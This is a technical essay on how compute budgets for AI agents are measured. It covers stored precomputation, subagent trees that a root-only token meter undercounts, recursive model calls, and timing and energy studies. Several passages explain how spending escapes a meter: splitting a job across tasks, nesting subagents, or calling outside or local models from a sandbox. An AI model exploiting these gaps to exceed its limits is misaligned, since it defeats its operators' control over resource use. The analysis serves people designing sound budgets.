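Factoring shows how much work the oracle model can leave uncounted. Take a number N of 2,048 bits (about 617 digits) that is the product of two large primes, as in a common form of encryption. Suppose an oracle answers questions of the form "does N have a factor between 2 and x?" The smaller prime has at most 1,024 bits, and each answer halves the range in which it can lie, so about 1,024 questions are enough to find it. The model counts only these questions and some trivial arithmetic, even though no publicly known method can factor such a number on existing computers.

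A limit on tool calls also bounds the number of questions without bounding the computation used to answer them. Adding a limit on the length of the answers bounds how much information comes back, but still not the computation. Unlike a factoring oracle, a real tool has to do the work somehow, so the limit can be repaired by capping the computation per call. If each call can use at most T processor-hours, then q calls can use at most qT. T has to be in processor-hours rather than hours on the clock because a service might spread one call over a thousand machines. The search company or the solver's host can impose such a cap, but the person who sets the agent's budget often can't.

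### Advice, preprocessing and a lookup table

A service can stay under a cap on each call by having done the work beforehand. Complexity theory treats this possibility in two ways.

*Advice*, which Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced around 1980, is an extra string that an algorithm receives along with its input. The string may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself, and the computation needed to produce it is not counted. Advice can therefore make it possible to solve problems that no algorithm can solve alone. For example, if all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the advice for inputs of length n can be one bit that indicates whether program n ever stops. No algorithm can compute these bits for every n, because that would solve Turing's halting problem. But a machine that receives a string of n ones, with the right bit as advice, can answer immediately.

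*Preprocessing* is the practical version, and here the earlier work does count toward the total. A program takes P steps to build a data structure of S bytes, then answers each question in T steps. For m questions, the total is P + mT steps, or P/m + T per question.

Suppose an agent with the prime sieve from the earlier example will need to know how many primes there are up to n, for various values of n no larger than 100 million. It could rerun the sieve each time, or it could run the sieve once and store the running count, either for every number, at four bytes each, or for every 10,000th number.

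| Method | Storage (S) | Steps beforehand (P) | Steps per question (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No table | none | none | up to 350 million |
| Count for every 10,000th number | 40 kilobytes | 350 million | up to 40,000 |
| Count for every number | 400 megabytes | 350 million | 1 |

(These are rough figures. The small table leaves a gap of up to 10,000 numbers, which the agent has to sieve for each question, and it also needs a short list of primes.)

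If the values of n are spread evenly, the full table will have saved as many steps as it took to build after two or three questions. Averaged over a million questions, building it adds about 350 steps to each. A search index works the same way, with a far larger P and S that are shared among many more people.

### Whether earlier computation should count

One reason to leave past computation out is that per-task budgets already leave out the language model's training. Training and search indexes both store the results of earlier work, and each can replace the other to some extent, as GPT-5.5's small gain from search suggests. It would be odd to count the past computation behind a fact the agent looks up but not behind one it remembers. Counting past computation also has no natural stopping point, because the search engine runs on an operating system that someone compiled, on chips that other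 software helped to design. And if the computation used to build a widely used index is divided among all the queries it will ever answer, the share for any one task is likely to be tiny.

The case for counting the computation behind a stored answer is that the answer can replace the whole task. Results on the autocorrelation inequality discussed above are an example. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that, like the one built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains a small model while it works on a problem. According to a comparison by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, ThetaEvolve reached a bound of 1.50681 without AlphaEvolve's solution. AlphaEvolve had already reached 1.50317, and when ThetaEvolve started from that stored solution, it reached 1.50314. Nearly all of the quality of that last result came from AlphaEvolve's run, whose computation would not be counted by a meter that started with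 ThetaEvolve's. Mathematicians build on published results all the time, so this was not improper, but the second run's computation is a very poor measure of the total needed to reach 1.50314.

Stored work can also make the search itself cheap. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (2026) reports a search for better rules on how much computation a language model should use on a question. The search took only 160 minutes and cost $39.90, largely because the system tested each rule in a fixed replay environment instead of calling language models again. That price does not include creating the replay environment.

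These cases suggest treating general stored knowledge differently from results prepared for the task. An encyclopedia, a web index and a trained model all existed before anyone set the task, serve many purposes and usually leave the agent with work to do. A file that contains the answer, or a table that an agent built yesterday because it expected today's question, serves this task in particular and leaves the agent little to do. The definition of advice contains a similar distinction. Advice can depend on the input's length but not on the particular input, so it can't simply be the answer unless there are so few inputs of each length that the advice string can list all their answers.

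That exception makes the boundary hard to draw. The full table of prime counts is general, since it answers 100 million different questions, and it may have existed long before this task was set. But looking up the answer in it still replaces the whole task. The web also holds worked answers to many tasks that people set for agents, and a search might find one by luck. So neither the date of a stored result nor its generality determines whether it should count.

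What counts toward a budget probably has to depend on the budget's purpose. Past work matters little for predicting bills or for comparing agents that start with the same stored material. If the budget is meant to limit capability, general resources can be left out of the count as long as whoever set the limit tested the agent with the same resources, because the test will have shown what the agent can do with them. Results that the agent or its operator computed for the task should count in full, even if they come from an earlier session. Otherwise, someone could fit a large job under a small budget by dividing it into enough tasks.

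## Subagents and calls to other models

When an agent hands part of its task to another language model, that model's work can be measured in tokens, unlike the work of a test suite or a solver. A company usually counts these tokens for billing, but they appear in the agent's budget only if the meter covers the second model. A meter that covers only the first agent can miss nearly all the tokens a task uses.

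### How an agent starts a subagent

Anthropic describes a typical arrangement in the documentation for its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude. The delegating agent, called the parent, makes a tool call containing a written instruction, such as "read every file in the payments folder and list the functions that handle card numbers". The software then starts a second model instance, the subagent, with a fresh conversation and runs it in its own loop. The subagent may read forty files and change its approach twice, but only its final message goes back to the parent, as the result of the tool call.

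The main reason to work this way is to save room in the parent's context. If the parent read the forty files itself, their text would stay in its conversation and add to the cost of every later request. Subagents can also have their own instructions and a restricted set of tools, and several can run at once, which saves time.

The parent's token count therefore includes very little of the subagent's work. If the instruction takes 100 tokens and the report takes 500, the parent's count rises by 600, whether the subagent used 5,000 tokens or 500,000.

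Unlike other subagents, which start fresh, a *fork* begins with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. Ten forks of a parent with 100,000 tokens of history therefore start with a million tokens of context in total, although servers can reuse much of the stored processing. A fork's later work still stays out of the parent's context.

### A tree of 85 agents

A subagent can start its own subagents. Suppose each agent starts four, down to three levels below the root (the agent that received the task), and every agent uses 50,000 tokens.

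| Level | Agents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 50,000 |
| First level below | 4 | 200,000 |
| Second level below | 16 | 800,000 |
| Third level below | 64 | 3,200,000 |
| Total | 85 | 4,250,000 |

A meter on the root shows about 50,000 tokens, or 1.2 percent of the total. In general, with b children per agent and d levels below the root, the number of agents is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

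A fourth level would bring the tree to 341 agents and about 17 million tokens without changing the root's reading. Giving every agent its own enforced limit of 50,000 tokens doesn't help, because all 85 agents in the example stay within it.

Real trees are less regular than this, and many tasks involve no subagents. But the model decides when to start subagents and how many. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the prompts, such as one agent for simple fact-finding and more than ten subagents for complex research, which amounts to an advisory budget. According to the current SDK documentation, Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. In one configuration, the software instructs Opus 5 not to start subagents unless asked, but Anthropic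 cautions that this instruction only steers the model and recommends also enforcing limits on depth, concurrency and spending.

The average per agent can mislead in a similar way. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which teams of agents built software applications. As the teams grew, total token use kept rising, but tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose again. If the root were a typical member of such a team, its meter would show consumption falling as the team grew to about eight, even though the whole task was using more tokens.

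### What agent software reports

The Claude Agent SDK sends the developer several totals at the end of a run. The usage field covers only the main loop, not the subagents. The modelUsage field, which is broken down by model, and the estimated cost in dollars both cover the whole tree. For the 85 agents, usage would show about 50,000 tokens and modelUsage about 4.25 million. Anthropic tells developers to rely on modelUsage because usage "undercounts as soon as nesting occurs".

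The full count exists, but a developer may instead read the field with the more obvious name. If the program crashes, its last message may show zero for every total. When no earlier total exists, the developer can then recover only part of the main loop's tokens and none of the subagents'. Anthropic describes the dollar figure as an estimate that the customer's computer calculates from a price list, and advises against using it to bill anyone.

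Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in agents, has had a wider gap in its reporting. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *In SDK , sub agent token calculation*, Aadhithya_Manivannan asked why the usage figure for a run left out the subagents' tokens. Cursor confirmed the omission. It meters and bills for those tokens as normal, but version 1.0.24 of its SDK doesn't report them. Developers can't reconstruct the counts from the live stream of events either, because the software filters out the messages that contain them.

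A customer can get the total from Cursor's administrative records, which file each subagent's requests under the parent's identifier. This requires a team key, and the records aggregate by the hour. An hourly record is good enough for checking a bill. It is no use for stopping a run that is over in ten minutes. (The thread is undated, and Cursor said it was tracking the problem, so later versions may differ.)

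In both cases the company that serves the model knows the full count, because it has to charge for it. The figure that reaches the developer's program omits part of that count, and a home-made budget would most naturally use that figure.

### Calls to a different model

A subagent can run on a different model from its parent. In Anthropic's example, the main agent runs on Opus and its subagents run on Haiku, a smaller model. An agent can also call another model for a single reply, without giving it tools or running it in a loop.

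Adding up tokens across models measures computation poorly. A model with 100 billion active parameters does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with 10 billion. If the smaller model is the root and uses 50,000 tokens, and it calls the larger one, which generates another 50,000, a meter on the root records half of the tokens but only about an eleventh of the arithmetic.

Calls to a different model may also not appear in the provider's records. Code in a sandbox with network access and a valid key can send requests to another company's model, and that company bills for the tokens. The SDK's whole-tree total would not include these requests, because it covers only those the SDK itself makes. An openly available model running on a graphics processor inside the sandbox may not produce a token bill. To the operator, it looks like any other program that uses the processor heavily,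 unless somebody has arranged to count its tokens.

### Recursive language models

A parent agent that starts subagents through ordinary tool calls has to write an instruction for each one, so its own output limits how many it can start. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system without that limit, in which the model writes code that calls a model.

The software stores the user's prompt, which may run to millions of tokens, as a variable in a Python session. The root model receives only the prompt's length, its opening words and directions for reading parts of it. The root then writes code to examine the text, and that code can send any piece of text to a language model and get back the reply. The software runs the code, keeps the results in variables and shows the root only the first part of anything the code prints. The root keeps writing code until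 the code assigns a value to a variable named Final, and that value becomes the answer. The root may never have read most of the prompt, most of the replies or even the whole answer.

Suppose the prompt is a list of 1,000 customer complaints. A short loop can send each complaint to a model, which takes 1,000 calls. Adding a nested loop to compare every pair takes 499,500 calls. At 500 tokens per call, the first program uses 500,000 tokens and the second about 250 million, although the root model wrote perhaps twenty more tokens for the second. If the root model instead had to write a 50-token instruction for each pair, it would generate about 25 million tokens itself.

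Lin and Xu observed the same thing about loops in ordinary code, but the effect on a compute budget is much larger here because each pass through the loop uses hundreds of tokens of inference.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the root's share is easy to bound. If the root's context holds K tokens and the software adds at most c tokens per round, there can be at most K/c rounds. With GPT-5's context of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per round, the limit is 136 rounds. But each round "can launch arbitrarily many sub-calls".

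Most runs in their experiments were cheap. They tested the system on OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions about pairs of entries in a 32,000-token document, with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 at an average cost of $0.16. The recursive system scored 58.0 for $0.33. When the models it called could also write code and call models, down to three levels, it scored 76.0 for $0.39. At those prices, the code almost certainly didn't call a model for every pair. It would be cheaper to have a model label each entry once and then compare the labels in ordinary Python.

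But the cost varied widely between runs. The recursive system's median cost was lower than the plain model's, but its mean was higher because some runs kept going when the system had trouble finding an answer. On a related test with two levels of calls, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Zhang and colleagues warn of "exploding sub-call costs" and leave the problem to future work. Commercial software has moved in the same direction. Anthropic's SDK now includes a tool for coordinating dozens to hundreds of agents from a script that runs outside the conversation.

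### The early case for more agents

Leaving subagents out of a budget matters mainly if they improve results, and Anthropic made the best-known early case that they improve them greatly. In its 2025 research system, a lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On an internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the work and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

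According to Anthropic, single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 percent.

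Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem", which attributes their success more to computation than to teamwork. The figures can't separate the two, because Anthropic doesn't report what a single agent would have scored with as many tokens as the team used. The share of variance explained by token use also doesn't show that tokens caused the success. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget, so token use wasn't the only factor.

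### Tran and Kiela's argument from information theory

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues that a single agent should do at least as well as a team when both have the same number of thinking tokens. Thinking tokens are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The messages are produced from the context, so M = g(C), where g may involve chance. Summarising can lose information about the answer, but it can't create any. In the notation of information theory,

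I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem. Tran and Kiela then show that the lowest achievable error rate of a predictor that sees C is no higher than that of one that sees only M. Their proof is simple. Whoever holds C can generate the messages from it and then answer exactly as the team would have done, so the holder of C can always match the team.

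The conclusion depends on three conditions, and each can fail in practice.

- The single agent must make full use of its context. Models often overlook relevant material in a long or cluttered one. If C̃ is the part that the agent manages to use, the theorem doesn't say whether C̃ or M tells it more about the answer.
- The messages must come from C alone. If subagents run their own searches, their reports contain facts that the parent never had.
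- Everything must fit in one context, which it can't when the material runs to ten million tokens.

Another problem is that the inequality doesn't include a token budget. It compares the best possible predictors, with no limit on how much they compute. For example, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so an agent that has read the number has, in this sense, all the information about the answer, but it may still be unable to find the factors.

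Having the single agent play every member of the team in turn partly repairs the argument, because the agent then writes the same messages with the same number of thinking tokens. But it also has to carry all of that reasoning in one growing context, so the argument again requires that the agent use its context well.

### One agent or several, at equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. The models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro) families. The table gives average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions for the single agent and two of the teams. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and workers take them in order. In the debate, two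 agents answer and criticise each other's answers, and a third chooses the final answer.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens and above; 100 tokens leaves room for hardly any reasoning. It leads the sequential team consistently, but its lead over the debate shrinks to less than one percentage point at the largest budgets. The results support the claim that teams give no advantage here better than they support the word "outperform" in the title.

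Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, is a partial exception. On the harder set of questions, its debates scored 3 to 5 points above the ordinary single agent at every budget of 500 tokens or more. Some of this gain may come from extra thinking, because Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens but didn't make the models use them all. With a cap of 1,000 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, single agents averaged between 217 and 286 visible thinking tokens, and sequential teams between 483 and 565. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompt that encouraged the single agent to think longer closed much of the gap with debate.

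Tran and Kiela also tested the condition about context by corrupting the text that Qwen3 received. The single agent did better than the sequential team when 30 percent of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the team did better at 70 percent. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept at least a small lead in most cases, including the most severe ones.

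None of the agents had tools, which limits how far the results apply to Anthropic's research system, where each subagent ran its own searches.

### PACE

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examines how much of the apparent benefit of agent teams remains in a fair comparison. The method records six resources for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. Crediting a team with a gain requires comparing it with agents that don't communicate and that had at least as much of the chosen resources. A gain is ruled out if non-communicating agents did as well with no more of those resources than the team.

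A debate costs more than the number of agents suggests. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent attempts, where r is the generated text's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five agents and three rounds this comes to 15 + 40r. In a debate of that size that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran, the measured figure was about 22 attempts. Many published comparisons nevertheless set a debate against a single attempt.

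In one of the nine published studies he re-analysed, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 percent of the time, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test. A simple majority vote over the answers the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7 percent of the time, so the debate used extra tokens and lowered the score. Across the studies that allow this check, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a baseline of several attempts.

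Eighteen of the comparisons match systems by iterations, the maximum number of times an agent may repeat its loop. They come from an experiment in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These 18 comparisons cover programming and command-line tasks. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents, with higher scores in 5 comparisons and the same or lower scores in 13. The average difference was the same across all 474 comparisons with repeated attempts or matched resources.

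These averages describe the nine studies and aren't an estimate for teams in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't choose the studies by a systematic search, and six of them were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams. Some, including the programming tests, used few questions. Tran and Kiela's paper is among the nine, so *PACE* and their experiment aren't independent evidence. Removing the sequential team, which *PACE* describes as close to a single agent thinking at length, moves the average difference in Tran and Kiela's data from −0.007 to +0.002, in effect a tie.

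Teams did better in a few places:

- With 100 thinking tokens, teams in Tran and Kiela's data led by about 7.7 points, but they fell behind from 500 tokens up.
- In one study, two teams scored 2 points higher on average than single agents of comparable cost, though without a match on each question.
- One team scored 96.5 percent against 57.0, but the two sides had different tools.
- Teams also tended to do better at retrieval that divides into parallel parts than at planning in sequence.

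### More computation, and why the root's meter misses it

These results suggest that much of the reported gain from multi-agent systems comes from extra computation. A single agent often does as well if it can think longer, or make several attempts and vote among them, which is a reason to try a single agent first.

A budget still can't safely ignore subagents. Tran and Kiela compared agents and teams with equal totals, but a meter on the root doesn't hold the total equal. In the 85-agent example, a limit of 50,000 tokens on the root permits a tree that uses 4.25 million. The relevant comparison is between that tree and one agent with 50,000 tokens. Evidence that one agent might do just as well with 4.25 million tokens doesn't make the tree any less capable. If the benefit of extra agents comes from their computation, a meter on the root doesn't count the source of that benefit.

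How much the omission matters depends on the task. On the questions that Tran and Kiela used, accuracy hardly rose after 1,000 or 2,000 thinking tokens, so more agents would have added little. The gain can be very large when a program can check each attempt. Suppose a subagent has a 2 percent chance of finding a way to crash some software. If the 64 agents at the bottom of the tree make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The agents don't need to cooperate, and the root only has to read which attempt passed the check.

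### Where splitting the work helps at equal computation

Some tasks do seem to benefit from being divided among agents, even when the total computation is the same. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same prompts, tools and computational budgets. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On web navigation, teams whose members communicated directly scored 9.2 percent higher. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Dividing a fixed budget left each agent with less computation, and messages between agents used part of the budget.

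The equality is only approximate, since *PACE* classes it as a shared ceiling on iterations, and agents can use different numbers of tokens per iteration. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of a task. That threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, so it is a rough guide at best.

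Zhang and colleagues tested recursive language models both with and without calls to other models, keeping the code in both cases, which gives a cleaner measure of what the calls add. On OOLONG-Pairs, allowing one level of calls raised the score from 43.9 to 58.0 and lowered the average cost from $0.69 to $0.33. On the related test OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line of a long text, the score rose from 36.0 to 56.0 and the cost from $0.37 to $0.43. But on questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, which don't fit in GPT-5's context, the system reached 88.0 percent without calls and 91.3 percent with them, at more than twice the cost. Most of the performance on those questions came from using code to search for the relevant passages. With the weaker Qwen3-Coder as the root model, calls sometimes made the results worse, partly because the model often made errors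 in writing code.

Dividing a task among subagents can also reduce the total computation. Suppose one agent reads 100 documents of 5,000 tokens each, one per request. Each request includes everything read so far, so the model processes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 25 million, input tokens. Ten subagents that read ten documents each process a total of 2.75 million, plus a little for their reports. Storing earlier processing for reuse removes much of this difference, but not all. The saving is real only if the documents can be understood separately.

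Information can be divided too, for instance when subagents have access to different files. The subagents then have to share what they know, which models may do badly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents running on a small model different clues about which of four candidates to choose. The clues they all saw pointed to the wrong candidate, and the clues split among them pointed to the right one. After a debate that used about 23,600 tokens, the team was right 18.2 percent of the time. Thirty separate calls with a vote used about the same number of tokens and were right only 1 percent of the time. But when the agents in a debate received messages copied from other questions, they were right 24.8 percent of the time, using about 50 percent more tokens. So the team's higher score doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. Guessing would have given 25 percent, and one agent that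 received all the clues was right 92.5 percent of the time using 777 tokens. Every agent had mentioned all of its own clues in only 6 percent of cases.

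## Measurements of computation outside the model

Several research groups have timed agents to measure how much of a run is spent outside the language model. Their figures range from 2 percent to 90 percent, mostly because the groups ran different workloads and counted different things.

### Where the time goes

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, profiled five agent systems on two machines. Both machines had large processors, with 64 and 72 cores, but one had an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 graphics processor and the other a faster H200. The language models had at most 32 billion parameters. One system answered questions from a 115-gigabyte collection of web documents, and searching the collection took 81 to 89 percent of the time from request to answer. When working on large molecules, a chemistry agent spent 85 to 88 percent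 of its time calculating their three-dimensional shapes. The paper's headline claim that tool work on the processor can take up to 88 percent of total time is based on workloads like these. In a third system, which solved mathematics problems using an online calculator, the model took 77 to 88 percent of the time.

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two openly available models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion), on a server with two Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Across five benchmarks, the model took 71 to 98 percent of the run time and tools took 2 to 29 percent.

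In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used Claude Code, on a 24-core machine. They recorded 144 runs on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software bugs to fix. GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local graphics processor, attempted 111 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed over the internet, attempted 33 of them. On average, the model took 40 to 45 percent of the time, start-up 31 to 48 percent and tools 13 to 24 percent.

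*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey, covering ten applications, most of which use large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In five of the ten, the parts other than the model took about as much time as the model or more.

| Study | Workload | Time outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Searching a large document collection | 81–89% |
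| Raj and colleagues | Chemistry, large molecules | 85–88% |
| Raj and colleagues | Chemistry, medium molecules | 42–47% |
| Raj and colleagues | Writing and running code | 25–65% |
| Raj and colleagues | Mathematics with an online calculator | 12–23% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis (DABstep) | 2–4% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | up to 18% |
| Yuan and colleagues | General questions, often needing the web (GAIA) | up to 29% |
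| Zheng and colleagues | Fixing software faults, with start-up | 55–60% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Fixing software faults, without start-up | 20–35% |
| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop computer | over 70% |
| Chang and colleagues | Machine-learning research | 90% |

### Why the figures disagree

The split of time between the model and its tools depends heavily on the task, even with the same agent. Chang and colleagues gave Claude Code six kinds of request. The model took up to 90 percent of the time on some, such as questions about films, and tools took up to 84 percent on others, such as requests involving maps.

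Start-up time explains most of the gap between the two studies that used Claude Code. Zheng and colleagues included the time taken to prepare each task's container and launch the agent. Most of the preparation time was spent changing the ownership of several gigabytes of files. Yuan and colleagues divided run time only between the model and its tools. Without start-up, the model's average share in *AgentCgroup* rises to about 80 percent with Haiku and 65 percent with GLM. The first figure is within Yuan and colleagues' range and the second is just below it, so the two studies conflict much less than their abstracts suggest.

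The speed of the model matters too. If tools take T seconds and the model takes M seconds, and the two don't overlap, the tools' share is

T / (T + M).

Suppose the tools' time T is 40 and the model's time M is 60. Doubling the model's speed raises the tools' share from 40 to 57 percent, although the tools do the same work. Raj and colleagues observed this in their coding agent, where running code took 25 to 38 percent of the time on the machine with the slower graphics processor and up to 65 percent on the machine with the faster one. Chang and colleagues used a slower model in a research assistant. They replaced the model that wrote and summarised its reports, which generated 51 tokens a second, with one that generated 21. Language models' share of the time rose from 38 to 49 percent, and the total time rose from 10 hours to 14.

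Other people's requests can have the same effect. A server that handles several requests together produces each one's tokens more slowly. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, going from one request at a time to four raised the time per token from 7 to 30 milliseconds, which made the model, rather than the desktop it was operating, the slowest part of the system.

Yuan and colleagues count a subagent's whole run as one of its parent's tool calls. On GAIA, with Qwen in its reasoning mode, these calls averaged 916 seconds, much of it presumably inference. Their figure for tools therefore includes some language-model computation. It is a fair measure of what a meter on the parent would miss, but it overstates the work done by ordinary programs.

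### The spread between tasks

Averages are a poor guide to any single task. Excluding start-up, the tools' share in *AgentCgroup* ranged from 0 to 86 percent. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. The number of exchanges between the model and its tools helped predict how long a run would last but was almost no help in predicting its peak memory use, which depended on what the tools were doing.

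A few long runs also pull the mean up. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured time outside the model on 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On one processor core, the mean was 25 seconds and the median was 11. An allowance set at the mean would be more than twice what the typical task needed and far too small for the slowest tasks, which took over 90 seconds.

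### Energy and money

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a whole server while an agent worked through 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B on two RTX Pro 6000 graphics processors, alongside two 48-core ordinary processors. The server drew 1,406 watts on average:

| Component | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 785 W | 55.9% |
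| Ordinary processors | 333 W | 23.7% |
| Memory | 14 W | 1.0% |
| Fans, power conversion and other parts | 274 W | 19.5% |

A meter on the graphics processors alone would therefore miss about 44 percent of the energy. The missing energy mostly reflects how the server was built, not the agent's use of tools, and a machine with smaller processors would give a different figure. Luo and colleagues also ran mathematics problems and ordinary chat requests on the same server, with no tools, and the share outside the graphics processors stayed between 41 and 45 percent across all three workloads. The ordinary processors drew slightly more power when serving chat, about 340 watts, than when the agent was running commands and test suites.

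Energy use also depends on how busy the machine is. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same model serving a steady stream of chat requests. The chat server could process many requests at once, while the agent ran by itself, reread a growing context and left the graphics processors idle during tool calls.

A tool's share of a workload's time can differ greatly from its share of the energy. Raj and colleagues measured dynamic energy, which is the energy a chip uses beyond what it draws when idle. On the machine where running code took up to 65 percent of the coding agent's time, the CPU accounted for only 10 to 16 percent of the dynamic energy when the system handled a few requests at once. For document search, which keeps the CPU busy, the CPU's share was 61 percent.

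The sandbox in Chang and colleagues' machine-learning research agent accounted for 90 percent of the time and over 99 percent of the estimated cost at public cloud prices, because it included a rented graphics processor.

### Waiting is not computing

Processors draw power even while they wait. In Luo and colleagues' server, the GPUs drew about 150 watts during tool calls, when they were nearly idle, compared with about 800 watts during inference. Raj and colleagues found that on one of their machines the idle CPU drew 140 watts and the idle GPU 142. An agent that waits ten minutes for a web page therefore uses energy the whole time without getting closer to an answer.

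Elapsed time has the same problem. In *AgentCgroup*, runs averaged 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM, and used an average of 13.2 and 7.6 percent of one processor core. Multiplying these gives just under 50 seconds of work by one core in both cases, including whatever the agent's own software used. By the earlier conversion, a model with 100 billion active parameters does that much arithmetic in two or three tokens. Yet start-up and tools took more than half the elapsed time.

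Agents that train models are at the other extreme. In *MLExpert* (2026), each agent has up to 12 hours on an H200 to work on a machine-learning competition. If it kept the chip fully busy at the rate assumed earlier, it would do as much arithmetic in the sandbox as the same large model does in 216 million tokens. This agent and a bug-fixing agent could both spend most of their elapsed time outside the model, even though the amount of computation done there differs by a factor of tens of millions.

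Agents in everyday use wait even more than those in experiments, because they have to wait for people. Chang and colleagues examined one day of records from a commercial coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. In the median session, the model and tools were active for only 20 percent of the time. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, for instance while a person decided whether to approve an action, and the sandbox stayed reserved throughout.

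A faster machine doesn't help much with this kind of work. Adiletta and colleagues recorded a model's responses once and replayed them on different hardware settings, so that the agent issued the same commands every time, and they subtracted the simulated inference time. Going from one core to eight cut the mean time per task from 25.4 to 24.1 seconds. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz cut the median from 12.1 to 10.3 seconds. Apparently most of these commands either had little work to divide among cores or were waiting for something other than the processor.

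### Whether more resources change the result

Replaying fixed responses can show how quickly an agent's commands run, but not whether the agent would have tried something different or got further on a better machine. An experiment in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) comes closer to answering that question.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, surrounding software and tasks in each. In the strictest setting, a container got exactly the recommended amount and the system killed it if it went over, while the loosest setting had no cap.

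| Resources | Runs that failed through infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Fewer crashes can explain only part of the six-point gain in success. Infrastructure errors fell by 5.3 points, but most of that drop came between the first and second rows, where success hardly changed because most of the runs that crashed would have given a wrong answer anyway. Between the second and third rows, errors fell by only 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes account for less than half of that gain at most. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running test suites that need a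 lot of memory.

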